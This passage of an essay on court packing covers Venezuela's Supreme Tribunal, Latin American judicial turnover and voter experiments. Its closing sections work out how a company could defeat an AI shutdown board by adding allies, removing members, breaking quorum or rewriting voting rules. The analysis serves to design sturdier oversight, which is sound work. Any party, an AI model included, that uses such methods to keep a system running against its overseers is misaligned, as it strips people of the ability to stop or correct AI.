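Each of the six chambers got two of the twelve new seats. According to Caracas Chronicles' *A Note on Supreme Tribunal Reform*, the constitutional chamber grew from five justices to seven, and the other five grew from three to five each.

In the electoral chamber, two pro-government appointments would turn a 2–1 opposition majority into a 3–2 government majority, even if no sitting judge left. Two such appointments would also give the government a majority in any other three-member chamber where it already had one ally. On the full bench, twelve pro-government appointments would turn a 10–10 split into a 22–10 government majority.

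The electoral chamber had the fewest cases and, by all accounts, the least need for more justices. Human Rights Watch suggested in 2004 that this might explain why the coalition insisted on enlarging every chamber. Adding seats only to the electoral chamber during a dispute about the recall would have made the purpose obvious, while adding two seats to every chamber looked more like a general reform.

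### Removals first, appointments later

The coalition used its new powers of removal before it filled any of the new seats. It began with Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the generals. In 2002 the Assembly had voted to annul his appointment because it said he had given false information about his qualifications, but the tribunal had blocked the removal while it considered his appeal. The appeal was still undecided in June 2004, when the Assembly annulled his appointment again under the new law. This time the constitutional chamber rejected his challenge, reasoning that the Assembly was merely applying the law. A few months later the same chamber revoked his ruling on the generals.

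Alberto Martini and Rafael Hernández, the two regular members of the electoral chamber who had ruled for the recall petition, were the next to leave. In May the attorney general had told Human Rights Watch that he did not think the new power of suspension could apply retroactively. In June the council of the three citizen-branch officials, which included him, found that both justices had committed a serious offence in the recall case. They retired in July to avoid an indefinite suspension.

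Chávez won the recall referendum in August. The twelve new seats were still empty, so they cannot have affected any court ruling on the vote, but the two justices most likely to rule against the government on it had already left. The coalition got its immediate result by removing judges, and the added seats then made its control of the tribunal much more secure.

In December 2004 the Assembly filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies, including those left by Arrieche, Martini and Hernández. It also appointed 32 substitutes, making all 49 appointments in one day by simple majority. The coalition did not show opposition members the names until the vote. Pedro Carreño, a pro-government member, said, "This time we will not score own goals," and added that nobody on the list would act against them.

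If the remaining justices stayed in their supposed camps, the government now had between 25 and 27 of the 32 seats, depending on which side had held the two other vacant seats. One substitute justice had signed the electoral chamber's ruling on the recall petition, and others had sat in the case of the generals. By choosing 32 substitutes of its own, the coalition made it much less likely that an absence or a recusal would change the majority again.

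### From the tribunal to the lower courts

The Supreme Tribunal appoints and dismisses all lower-court judges through its Judicial Commission, a committee of six justices. Chávez's allies had a majority on the commission even when the full tribunal was evenly split, so they could pressure lower courts before they controlled the tribunal.

Most lower-court judges had little protection from dismissal, because only 20% of the 1,732 judges had permanent posts in 2004. The constitution required public competitions for these posts, but the judiciary had suspended the competitions in March 2003. The commission claimed that its power to dismiss temporary judges had "no substantive limit whatsoever". On 2 March 2004 it fired three judges who had just released people detained during anti-government protests. Two of them held provisional posts, and Rincón himself said that provisional judges were entitled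 to a normal disciplinary procedure. Appeal courts later upheld all three judges' decisions.

Emptying a court can also help a government. In October 2003 a disciplinary body dismissed four of the five judges on Venezuela's second-highest court, which heard challenges to government decisions and had often ruled against Chávez's administration. The fifth had already retired. The dismissed judges appealed, but the Supreme Tribunal neither ruled on their appeals nor filled the seats. Rincón told Human Rights Watch that the appeals were "not a high priority". More than half a year later, the lower court still lacked a quorum, and by one estimate as many as 2,000 challenges to government action were waiting.

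The packed tribunal extended these methods to the whole judiciary. One of its new members was Luis Velázquez Alvaray, a principal sponsor of the 2004 law in the Assembly. His colleagues made him president of the Judicial Commission, and he oversaw the removal of 400 lower-court judges. The commission appointed hundreds of others to permanent posts. The coalition gained influence over more than 1,700 judicial posts through the 49 people the Assembly had voted on in December 2004, without another vote in parliament.

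By December 2007 about 54% of judges had permanent posts, according to government figures. Human Rights Watch had called for more secure posts in 2004, but it thought the increase meant much less when a captured tribunal had chosen the judges. Permanent posts protect judges from whoever holds power next, but in Venezuela they came after the purge, so they mainly protected the judges the packed tribunal wanted to keep.

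### How the packed tribunal ruled

In 2008 Human Rights Watch concluded that the tribunal usually responded to abuses of power with "passivity and acquiescence". It often delayed or found a procedural reason not to decide, much as Hungary's Constitutional Court did in the university case.

Several lawyers challenged the 2004 law soon after Chávez signed it. The tribunal took three years to rule, then dismissed the petitions on the ground that the petitioners had lost interest. A justice who disagreed told Human Rights Watch that the petitioners had finished their submissions and were waiting for the tribunal. The tribunal also refused to recuse three justices who held seats created by the law, including Velázquez Alvaray. It held that there was no possibility that this could influence them, although they would have lost their seats if the law had been struck down.

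In 2007 Chávez proposed 69 constitutional amendments, one of which would have removed the tribunal's power to review emergency decrees. Lawyers argued that changes on this scale needed a constituent assembly. The tribunal declined to consider the question until after the referendum, with one justice dissenting. The tribunal's president, Luisa Estella Morales, had been executive secretary of the commission that drafted the original proposal and had publicly argued that no constituent assembly was necessary. The tribunal refused to recuse her. Voters rejected the amendments in the referendum.

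The case of the television channel RCTV shows that the tribunal could act quickly when it wanted to. After Chávez accused RCTV of supporting coup plotters, the government refused to renew its licence, which expired in May 2007. RCTV asked the tribunal for an injunction to stay on the air. The tribunal refused, and more than a year later it had still not given a final judgment. But when opponents of RCTV filed a petition, the tribunal immediately allowed a new state channel to use RCTV's transmitters.

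The tribunal sometimes ruled for critics of the government. In October 2005 it held that the attorney general could not sue the newspaper *El Universal* over an editorial criticising his office. In April 2006 it found that a prosecutor had violated the rights of Ibéyise Pacheco, whom he had accused of perjury. These rulings did the government little harm, and they made the tribunal look more independent than it was.

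Human Rights Watch chose prominent cases and did not count all the rulings, so its findings cannot show how often the government won. A Caracas Chronicles post advising opposition leaders claims that the tribunal had "literally never ruled against the government" since the 2004 law, but gives no count or method. The *El Universal* ruling went against the attorney general, so the claim is at least exaggerated, though it may be close to the truth for cases that threatened the government's power.

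A useful count would include every case in which the state was a party, separate the important cases from the routine ones, and compare the results with those from before May 2004. Even that count could mislead, because people stop bringing cases they expect to lose, and a government can lose many small ones with little harm to itself. The strongest evidence of capture comes from particular disputes, such as the constitutional chamber's reversal of the ruling on the generals after the Assembly removed the judge who had written that ruling.

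### Changes in the tribunal up to 2026

Human Rights Watch proposed that the Assembly elected in 2010 vote on every justice appointed under the 2004 law and remove those who failed to win two-thirds support. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Venezuela* (2026), the government instead pushed justices into retirement and appointed new ones in 2010 and 2015, so that future parliamentary majorities could not influence the tribunal's membership.

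Control of the tribunal was valuable to the government after December 2015, when the opposition won a large majority in the Assembly. The government had originally wanted to disable the tribunal as a check on its power, but could now use it to disable another check, and the tribunal nullified the Assembly's powers.

The opposition considered packing the tribunal in turn, but the constitutional chamber could strike down any law that did so. Caracas Chronicles suggested copying the 2004 law word for word, except to expand that chamber from seven justices to fifteen. The eight new justices would have outnumbered the old ones, and the chamber could not easily have annulled the same text that had created its existing majority. The plan assumed that captured judges would be embarrassed to contradict themselves, and little in their record supports that.

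In 2017 the Assembly instead swore in 33 rival justices in a public square in Caracas. Eje Central's *Asamblea de Venezuela juramenta a Tribunal alterno* reports that the sitting tribunal declared the appointments void and said the legislators should go to prison. Venezuela then had two bodies claiming to be its highest court, and the opposition's court eventually went into exile.

The government changed the tribunal's size again in 2022, after regaining control of the Assembly, and once more in 2026. It defended each change as a way to make the tribunal work better.

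| Year of the law | Number of justices | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | From 20 to 32 | To reduce the justices' workload |
| 2022 | From 32 to 20 | To improve efficiency and performance |
| 2026 | From 20 to 32 | To speed up proceedings |

Brasil de Fato reported that 12 of the 20 justices chosen for the smaller tribunal in April 2022 were already serving on it. The Assembly gave them new twelve-year terms, although the constitution allows only one. In August 2024 the tribunal ratified President Nicolás Maduro's disputed re-election, which the European Union and several Latin American governments refused to accept as legitimate. On 3 January 2026, after United States forces captured Maduro, the constitutional chamber ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president. Two of the justices who signed the order, Lourdes Suárez Anderson and Luis Damiani, had kept their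 seats in 2022, according to Diario de Los Andes' *Asamblea Nacional designa a los nuevos 20 magistrados del TSJ*.

Rodríguez's government began to change the tribunal in the spring. Eight justices asked to retire in April, and four others had already left or taken government posts. In May the Assembly restored the twelve seats it had abolished in 2022, leaving 24 to fill. The International Commission of Jurists doubted that the process would be independent, since Rodríguez had belonged to the government that weakened the courts. It called on the authorities to stop arbitrarily changing the number of justices.

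Talks with part of the opposition in August produced a broader agreement to replace the whole tribunal. The new nominations committee has 23 members, 12 from civil society and 11 from the Assembly, according to JURIST's *Venezuela National Assembly expands judicial nominations committee in step toward Supreme Court* (2026). The Academia de Ciencias Políticas y Sociales, Venezuela's law academy, objected in its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de Ley de reforma parcial* (2026) that the rule on the committee's membership was unconstitutional.

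Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección* reports that only 8 of the committee's 23 members are pro-government legislators. The government therefore cannot control the committee by their votes alone. But the committee only makes a first selection. The citizen branch then shortens the list, and the Assembly, where the government has an overwhelming majority, makes the final choice. Even if a better committee keeps unsuitable candidates off the list, the Assembly can still choose the most loyal of those who remain.

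Montero reports in *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* that by 20 November, 16 of the 20 current justices, including the court's president, had applied for seats on the new tribunal. The committee received 1,343 applications in all, and The Rio Times' *Venezuela Court Shortlist Due Near 17 Dec* (2026) reports that it expected to send its list to the citizen branch around 17 December. Global Voices' *Camino a la transición en Venezuela* (2026) reports that several Venezuelan civil-society groups support the renewal but warn that it could be cosmetic.

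## Comparisons across countries and studies of public opinion

Four famous cases can show how a government captures a court, but not how often governments try or which courts are most at risk. To answer those questions, researchers have collected cases from around the world and tracked the careers of thousands of judges. Others have run survey experiments to find out whether voters punish politicians who attack a court, since many scholars think that politicians' fear of voters protects judges in a democracy.

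### Counting attacks on courts

Kosař and Šipulová's table of court packing lists only attempts to pack the highest courts, all since the Second World War except Roosevelt's plan. They chose the cases for variety and invited readers to send in any they had missed.

This way of collecting cases distorts the totals. Kosař and Šipulová call adding seats the most common strategy, but their table has about 20 entries for it and roughly three times as many for replacing judges. This is probably because the table gives examples of each of the dozen or so ways governments can replace a judge, from impeachment to threats of violence.

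A success rate calculated from the table would probably be too high, because a law that passed is easy to find decades later, while a plan that ministers dropped in private may leave no trace. The rate would also depend on how success is defined, since Roosevelt's bill failed but he still got a favorable majority on the Court.

Sobreira's *How Courts Die* compares six countries: Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Poland, El Salvador and Israel. Leaders in all six tried to weaken or control the highest court, so the comparison cannot show how they differ from countries where nobody tried. The paper also cites the 2025 report of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates political systems. That report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, with autocracies outnumbering democracies for the first time in 20 years. But the number of autocracies is a poor guide to the number of attacks on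 courts, because an autocrat whose judges already obey has no need to replace them.

Any count of attacks on courts also depends heavily on what the researcher treats as an attack. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026), in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, say that members of the United States Congress often introduce court-curbing bills but rarely pass them. Driscoll and Nelson, in *The Costs of Court Curbing*, cite a count of 378 provisions that Congress passed between 1943 and 2005 to remove jurisdiction from the federal courts. Both statements could be true if most of those provisions were narrow, but a dataset that included all 378 would make American courts look as if they were under constant attack.

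### Why judges leave Latin America's highest courts

Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán avoid part of this problem by counting departures instead of attacks. Their earlier article, *Presidential Control of High Courts in Latin America*, covered 11 countries from 1904 to 2006 and modelled when new justices joined each supreme court. It separated natural causes of turnover, such as deaths and the end of legal terms, from political conditions that helped a president reshuffle the court.

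The 2026 article covers 18 Latin American countries from 1900 to 2021. It follows 3,994 justices of supreme courts and constitutional tribunals from appointment to departure, with one observation per justice per year (29,526 in total). The model estimates the chance that a justice leaves in a given year, accounting for the court's rules, the political situation, the justice's years of service, and whether the current president or ruling party appointed the justice.

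Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán studied what happens when a country changes the constitutional rules for its highest court. They classed a change as strengthening the court if, for example, it gave judges longer terms, granted them the power to review laws, fixed the number of seats or involved more institutions in appointing judges. They classed the opposite changes as weakening it. Both kinds were about equally common over the whole period, although under the military regimes of roughly 1965 to 1985 most changes to judges' tenure reduced it.

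In a year without reform, a justice had about a 15% chance of leaving. The chance was 21% in a year when a reform strengthened the court and 28% in a year when a reform weakened it. On a court of nine, that means an average of about 1.4 departures in a year without reform, 1.9 in a year of strengthening, and 2.5 in a year of weakening. More sweeping reforms were associated with more departures.

| Reform in that year | One feature changed | Three features changed |
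|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the court | 18% | 26% |
| Weakening the court | 22% | 43% |

A politician who expects to choose the new judges can gain from a reform that makes the court stronger. The Dominican Republic's 1963 constitution gave the courts the power to review laws and promised to protect judges' tenure, but only after the National Assembly had purged the judges then in office. President Juan Bosch appointed an entirely new supreme court that April. In September, a military coup removed him and his judges.

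Reforms that strengthen courts are easier to defend because voters and foreign donors approve of them. Of the 54 strengthening reforms in the data, 19 also weakened the court in some way. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán suggest that politicians may combine the two deliberately, using the popular part to win support and the weakening part to remove judges faster. They have not shown that this was the motive in those 19 cases.

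#### Do powerful courts attract more attacks?

Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán argue that politicians have more reason to capture a court when it can overrule them. Life tenure can add to the danger, because a president cannot simply wait for hostile judges' terms to end. Argentina's constitution gives Supreme Court justices life tenure, yet governments forced out a majority of them in 1947, 1955, 1958, 1966, 1973, 1976 and 1983.

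The estimates support only part of this argument. Departures rise in the year a court gains power, but courts that already have the power to review laws lose slightly fewer judges than courts without it, other things being equal. Judges with life tenure also leave much less often than judges with fixed terms, partly because fixed terms run out. So life tenure has not, on balance, shortened the average Latin American judge's time in office.

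Members of separate constitutional tribunals leave more often than supreme court justices, which fits the idea that a small body with concentrated power makes an attractive target. But tribunal members also tend to have shorter terms, and the model controls for life tenure but not for the length of fixed terms, so some of the extra departures may be ordinary retirements. The evidence that granting new powers is risky is stronger than the evidence that already having them is risky.

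### Fixed seats and the switch to purging

A legislature that can change a court's size by ordinary law can add seats to dilute the influence of hostile judges without removing them. If the constitution fixes the number of seats, the legislature must first amend it, which often takes more votes than supporters of the change have. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, like some earlier researchers, argue that fixing the number of seats can push a government towards purging, because replacing judges is then the only quick way to get a friendly court.

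They compare the political costs of a government's options. The government can obey the court, at cost *S*₁. It can purge the court openly at cost *V*, after which obeying the new judges costs nothing. Or it can pass a law or amendment that weakens the court, at cost *C*₃, and then live with any remaining unwelcome rulings, at cost *S*₃. It will consider a purge if *V* is less than *S*₁, but will choose the reform instead if *C*₃ + *S*₃ is less than *V*. They add a fourth option, strengthening the court, with its own costs *C*₄ and *S*₄.

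Suppose a government rates the harm to itself at 10 for obeying the court, 6 for openly purging it, and 4 for adding seats, including 1 for unwelcome rulings afterwards. The government adds seats. If a constitutional rule then raises the harm from adding seats to 9, the government purges the court instead, so the rule protects the number of seats but not the judges. The government would obey only if the harm from each method exceeded 10, so fixing the court's size protects it only alongside strong rules against removing judges.

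In the Latin American data, judges leave more often when the constitution fixes the size of their court. The estimated effect is about as large as that of a new administration taking office in the past two years, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 45% of the region's courts had such a rule over the period. Nine reforms introduced the rule and 14 abolished it, which suggests that politicians found it inconvenient.

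This is indirect evidence for a switch to purging, because the model counts all departures without identifying which ones a government forced. Courts with a fixed size may also have differed from the others in ways the model does not capture.

Judges were also more likely to leave in years when their court gained seats. They would have been less likely to leave in those years if expanding a court made removals unnecessary. In Argentina, Justice Bacqué resigned in protest when Menem enlarged the Supreme Court in 1990. In Venezuela, Chávez's coalition used a single law to add seats and remove judges. A fixed court size seems to prevent a government from adding seats, while a flexible size leaves it free to use both methods.

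Some cases fit that version of the argument well. Poland's constitution fixes the size of the Constitutional Tribunal, and there PiS took seats that others had filled and sidelined sitting judges. PiS could change the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary law, and there it also added seats. Versteeg recounts that legislators in the US state of Georgia proposed a constitutional amendment in the 2007–2008 session to enlarge its supreme court to thirteen seats. After the amendment stalled, they returned to a plan for nine, the most the constitution allowed, and passed it in 2016. Nobody purged the Georgia court, perhaps because nine seats were enough.

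#### Other explanations for turnover

Countries often rewrite their constitutions during political upheavals, which might remove judges whatever the new constitution says. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán control for military takeovers, new administrations and the strength of electoral democracy, and the effect of constitutional reform remains. Military takeovers were associated with many more departures, and stronger democracy with fewer. Their earlier article *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014) addressed the problem more directly with a two-stage model designed for cases in which unobserved factors drive both constitutional change and judicial turnover. It still found that constitutional change was a significant cause of judicial instability.

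Another possibility is that purges lead to more purges. In *The Legacies of Judicial Instability in Latin America*, Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola propose a theory of "serial replacement", in which drastic change makes further drastic change more likely, just as one military coup encourages the next. On this view, Argentina's courts kept losing their majorities mainly because earlier governments had shown that it could be done, and less because of a change in the rules. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different advice. Strengthening the courts might be safe in a country with no history of purges but would be a serious risk in one with a long history of them.

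Birth dates are missing for many justices, so the model uses years of service in place of age. It also counts only constitutional reforms, because nobody has systematically collected the region's ordinary laws on courts. Menem enlarged the court by ordinary law in 1990, so the model does not count this as a reform, although it allows separately for any increase in seats.

### Do voters punish attacks on a court?

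Political scientists often explain judicial independence by arguing that politicians leave a court alone when enough citizens value it and would stop voting for a politician who attacked it. Driscoll and Nelson point out that researchers had rarely tested whether citizens would do this. The 1937 polls recorded opinion of Roosevelt's plan, which is different from willingness to vote against him.

In August 2021, Driscoll and Nelson gave a representative sample of 2,000 Americans a short description of a senator. The senator either supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or only issued a statement honouring the Court. He belonged to the respondent's party or the other party, or his party was not stated. Driscoll and Nelson calculated a score from 0 to 1 based on respondents' approval of the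 proposal and of the senator, their willingness to campaign for him and their voting intention.

When respondents did not know the senator's party, a senator who supported the plan scored 0.14 lower than one who opposed it and 0.19 lower than one who honoured the Court. Both effects are moderate, at about half a standard deviation. Respondents also gave senators of their own party lower scores for supporting the plan. But party made more difference than the plan did. Among senators who supported the plan, those from the respondent's own party scored 0.42 and those from the other party scored 0.19.

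Most of the penalty came from the third of respondents who thought the Court most legitimate. They marked the senator down by about 0.20 for supporting the plan instead of opposing it, while Driscoll and Nelson found no evidence of such a penalty among the other two-thirds. Every group penalised him relative to the senator who honoured the Court, but the penalty was at least five times as large in the top third. A court can therefore be popular on average and still have few people who would act to defend it.

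Respondents also divided an imaginary $1,000 among the senator, his challenger and a Senate race elsewhere. The amounts below compare a senator who supported the plan with one who opposed it.

| Senator's party | Change for senator | Change for challenger | Change for other race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | −$132 | +$134 | No clear change |
| Respondent's own | −$104 | +$29 | +$75 |
| The other party | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

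People who disliked what their own senator had done mostly gave the money to a different race instead of to his opponent. Even those with the highest regard for the Court took $264 away from a senator of their own party and sent $237 of it to other races. A politician can survive this much more easily than a transfer of support to the other side. In a second experiment, respondents also learned the candidates' parties and positions on other issues, and both mattered more to their choice than whether a candidate had attacked the Court.

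Partisanship can also affect what people think of the attack itself. Driscoll and Nelson cite Bartels and Johnston (2020), who found that partisan conflict over the Court's decisions can by itself increase support for curbing it. In *Are Courts "Different?"* (2023), they also cite a study of historical surveys in which supporters of the New Deal favoured Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Court. Such voters may support a politician for weakening a court that blocks their party's programme.

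### Voters in countries where governments attacked the courts

Unlike most Americans in these experiments, Hungarians and Poles have seen a government capture their highest court, and their reactions may depend on how the government did it. In *The varying effect of court-curbing*, Aydin-Cakir (2023) distinguishes formal methods from informal ones, which break the constitution, such as removing or threatening judges on the government's own authority. She argues that informal methods should cause more public discontent. That would help explain why a party with enough votes to amend the constitution, like Fidesz, would do so each time it curbs the court.

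The evidence on how the public responds to attacks on courts is mixed. Large crowds protested against PiS's court laws in 2017, but the party's support had risen after it began attacking the courts, during a period of fast economic growth. *On motives and means* reports a face-to-face experiment with 1,014 people in Turkey, where attacks on courts are common. The experiment tested several forms of court curbing, along with the reasons populist leaders give for it, and found the same pattern in public trust for every form. Trust in a court and votes for the government are also different outcomes, so one may fall without the other.

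Voters may also need an independent court to alert them when an executive oversteps the constitution. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll 2025) draws on experiments about such violations in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. Citizens were more willing to punish the executive when a court they saw as independent was there to object, while weak courts could not create any public backlash. So a government that captures a court may lose little support for what it does afterwards, because that court's rulings no longer alarm anyone. Public opposition protects a court most before the capture, when many people may not yet see the danger.

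People who know more about a court are not always more inclined to defend it. For *Awareness of Executive Interference and the Demand for Judicial Independence*, Gandur, Chewning and Driscoll surveyed national samples in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland, and asked whether the executive had too much, too little or about the right amount of influence over the highest court. In Hungary and Poland, people who knew more about their court were more likely to perceive government influence over it, but greater awareness went with a stronger demand for independence only in the United States and Germany. These are correlations, and people who follow politics closely also tend to be committed partisans, so some informed Hungarians may have noticed the influence and approved of it.

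Party loyalty does not explain everything. *Partisanship, pragmatism or idealism* (2025) used a Hungarian survey from March 2022, taken just after the EU Court of Justice issued a major decision defending democratic rules. Government supporters were less willing to back retaliation against the court if they supported the European Union. Among opposition supporters, willingness to back retaliation depended on their commitment to the democratic norms the decision defended. A court may therefore gain some protection from belonging to a larger institution that people value for other reasons.

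### Where the two kinds of evidence conflict

Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán assume that attacking a prestigious court is exceptionally damaging for a politician, and they use this to explain why Congress rarely passes court-curbing bills. Driscoll and Nelson chose the United States because its Supreme Court was among the most respected in the world, and they still found only a modest penalty, concentrated in a third of the public. Yet no federal plan to add justices has got as far as Roosevelt's since 1937. If ordinary voters would have punished such a plan only mildly, something else must have helped to prevent it. The Senate's treatment of Roosevelt suggests that part of the reason was politicians' fear of what their opponents would do with the same power.

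Voters' reactions may also depend on the kind of attack. The senator in Driscoll and Nelson's experiment openly proposed to take cases away from the Court. The Latin American data suggest that governments often get judges to leave during reforms that sound favourable to the courts. Voters who would punish the senator might welcome such a reform. If so, the experiment would overstate the risk to a government that disguises its attack.

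Neither method can detect a court that gave in to a threat before the government acted on it. Suppose two courts face the same threat. One rules against the government, which then packs it. The other gives in and keeps all its judges. A study of turnover would make the second court look safer, although it is more thoroughly captured. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán find that justices appointed by the current president are much less likely to leave, so a long period without departures can reflect either loyalty or independence. They also note that a mere proposal from a legislative majority may be enough to make judges comply.

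Some scholars have argued that attacks on courts are rare because judges act strategically to avoid them. Versteeg answers that there are many real cases. That is true, but it does not show how many more there would have been if judges had never backed down. Overlooking the attacks that judges avoided this way makes courts look more independent than they are. The opposite error is to overlook governments that gave up an attack for fear of the voters, which also leave no record. This makes public opinion look less effective than it is, and nobody knows which error is larger.

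The closest evidence for a corporate or technical board is the experiment in *Are Courts "Different?"*. In the summer of 2019, Driscoll and Nelson asked 1,586 Americans about a senator who wanted to stop either the Supreme Court or the federal Department of Education from dealing with the treatment of LGBT students in public schools. In a third version, the senator only wanted to rename a post office after Benjamin Franklin. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the senator scored 0.52 when renaming the post office, 0.45 when attacking the department and 0.39 when attacking the Court.

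Attacking the agency therefore reduced support for the senator, but about half as much as attacking the Court did. The difference between the two effects was clear only when the senator belonged to the party opposing the respondent's. For a senator of the respondent's own party, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance. In voting intentions alone, there was no difference even for senators of the opposing party.

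The Department of Education is also well known, and every respondent had just read about the attack on it. Outside a survey, voters have to hear of a change before they can react to it. If one voter in ten learned that a company had replaced the members of its AI safety committee, and those who knew reacted as strongly as respondents did to the attack on the department, the average loss of support would be 0.007 instead of 0.07. This estimate applies only if there is a politician for voters to punish, and a company's managers do not stand for election. Employees, investors or regulators who object have other ways to act, which none of these experiments measured.

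## How many members must be added or removed

To control a veto body, a government or company may need to change one seat or a dozen, depending on how many allies it already has there, how many votes a refusal takes, and what happens if the body cannot decide. A rule that protects the body against added members can leave it more exposed to removals.

### The sum for a simple majority

Suppose a body has *n* members and decides by simple majority. *L* of them are loyal to the government it is meant to check, and the other *n* − *L* oppose it. The opposition's lead is

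(*n* − *L*) − *L* = *n* − 2*L*

If *L* of a body's *n* members support the government and the rest oppose it, the opposition leads by *n* − 2*L* votes. Adding an ally or removing an opponent cuts this lead by one, and replacing an opponent with an ally cuts it by two. Eliminating the lead only produces a tie, so to win a majority the government needs more than *n* − 2*L* additions, more than *n* − 2*L* removals, or more than half that number of replacements.

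At the start of 1937, the United States Supreme Court had nine justices, and Roosevelt could rely on three of them. If Hughes and Roberts are counted against him, his opponents outnumbered his supporters by three.

| Method | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding allies | 4 | 7 of 13 |
| Removing opponents | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Swapping | 2 | 5 of 9 |

Roosevelt eventually got his two replacements through ordinary retirements, when Black succeeded Van Devanter and Reed succeeded Sutherland. Those two appointments shifted the voting margin as much as adding four supportive justices would have.

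Roosevelt's bill would have allowed up to six new seats, two more than he needed for a majority. The extra two would have been useful because appointees do not always vote as expected. If *d* allies defect, a government that starts with *L* allies among *n* members must add more than *n* − 2*L* + 2*d* members. Each defector requires two extra seats because his vote moves from one side to the other. Six new justices would have given Roosevelt a majority of nine to six, so he would still have won after one defection but not after two. If a government replaces members instead of adding them, each expected defector requires only one more replacement.

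A government can also improve its position without reaching a majority. Kosař and Šipulová give the example of a government with four allies among fifteen judges that enlarges the court to eighteen and fills the new seats with allies. Its seven allies are still a minority, but it now needs to replace only three opposing judges to gain a majority, instead of four.

### Hungary and Venezuela

Hungary's Constitutional Court had eleven seats before Fidesz added four. Four friendly appointees would have given Fidesz a majority only if at least four of the existing judges were also friendly. With exactly four, the majority would have been eight to seven.

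Fidesz had filled three of the old seats, counting a vacancy it filled alongside the new ones, so it held seven of the fifteen. One reliable vote from the eight older judges would have given it a majority. The Court's narrow ruling against the judges' retirement age in July 2012 suggests that Fidesz could not count on that vote. It had to wait for one more ordinary replacement.

In Venezuela, Chávez's coalition wanted to add twelve seats to a tribunal of twenty. If allies filled all twelve, he would need only five friendly sitting justices for a majority of 17 out of 32. He was thought to have ten, so a single new seat would have given him a majority of 11 out of 21. The need for a majority on the full tribunal therefore does not explain why his coalition wanted twelve.

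The chambers are a better explanation, since two new seats in each were enough to reverse the opposition's majority in the electoral chamber. Kosař and Šipulová say the enlargement secured him a majority in every panel. For that, he would have needed at least one existing ally in each three-member chamber, because a chamber with none would have required four new seats.

### Rules for stopping an AI system

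A board that oversees an AI system need not decide by majority. Critch and Krueger (2020) consider committees that can order a shutdown in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. They suggest that shutting down some systems might require every overseer to agree, while any one overseer might be able to order the shutdown of others.

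Suppose four members of a five-member board want to stop the system and one sides with the company that operates it. The company can block the stop with a tie, because it only has to keep the votes for stopping below the required number.

If four of a board's five members want to stop an AI system and the fifth sides with the company, the number of members the company must add or remove depends on the voting rule. If stopping the system takes a majority, the company can block it by adding three allies, which makes the vote four to four. If any three members can stop the system, adding allies doesn't help, and the company must remove two of the four. If any one member can stop it, the company must remove all four.

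| Votes needed to stop the system | Allies added | Opponents removed | Opponents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of members | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Any three members | Never works | 2 | 2 |
| Any two members | Never works | 3 | 3 |
| Any one member | Never works | 4 | 4 |

If stopping the system takes a fixed number of votes, *k*, and *m* members want to stop it, the company must remove or replace *m* − *k* + 1 of those members to keep it running.

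Under the three-member rule, the company can't prevent a shutdown by adding allies, but it can do it by removing fewer opponents. If it removes two, the two who remain can still outvote its one ally and stop the system under majority rule, but they are one vote short under the three-member rule. A board could avoid this weakness by letting any three members stop the system, or a majority of those in office if that is fewer. Adding allies would still not help the company, and it would have to remove three opponents instead of two.

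Supermajority requirements make capture easier because they can reduce the number of members a government must add. Suppose a court of nine has three judges loyal to the government and needs a two-thirds vote to strike down a law. The six opponents have just enough votes. If the government adds one ally, the requirement rises to seven and the opponents fall one vote short. Under a simple majority rule, the government would have to add three allies just to force a tie.

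A company that can rewrite the voting rule may not need to change the membership. If the rule changes from "any one member can order a stop" to "all five members must agree to a stop", the company's single existing ally can block every stop.

### When the board cannot meet

Suppose the same board needs three members for a quorum, and the system is allowed to run until the board objects. If three members leave and the company delays their replacements, the other two cannot hold a valid vote. The company can then keep the system running without any allies on the board. Venezuela's government benefited in the same way when the court that heard challenges to its decisions lost its quorum.

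The result is the opposite if the system may run only while the board keeps renewing its permission, for example every month. If the board lacks a quorum, the system stops when the current permission expires. The company therefore needs a quorum and a majority in favour, which it can get by adding four allies or replacing two opponents with allies. Removing opponents alone doesn't work, because the board loses its quorum before the company's only ally has a majority.

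Under this rule, members who want to stop the system can also do so by staying away, because the board cannot renew the system's permission if three of them are absent. Critch and Krueger describe a technical equivalent, a system that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. Dismissing a password holder does not help the operator unless it can also issue a new password.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes different rules for starting and ending a halt in a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Any staff member could trigger an initial halt, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present the project's board with a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. The paper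 suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for more consequential ones, such as resuming training.

If resuming required a two-thirds vote, four of the board's five members would have to agree. Someone with one ally on the board would need to add seven more or swap three opponents for allies to restart training. Blocking a stop under majority rule took only three additions or two swaps, so restarting a halted system this way is harder than keeping a running one going.

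But if the halt lapses unless senior officials approve a longer pause, they can end it by doing nothing. A rule that keeps the halt in place until the board votes to resume would prevent this.

The proposal also recommends a single point of contact to carry out staff members' pause requests. This would make a halt faster, since an engineer would not have to persuade a chain of managers. But whoever appoints the contact could block every request by replacing that one person, no matter how many employees have the right to request a pause.

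The paper describes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, as a possible model for appointments. The board has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Three is a majority of five, so one party could still control ordinary decisions, but it would need a vote from outside the party to reach the four required for a two-thirds decision.

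### The price of an easy stop

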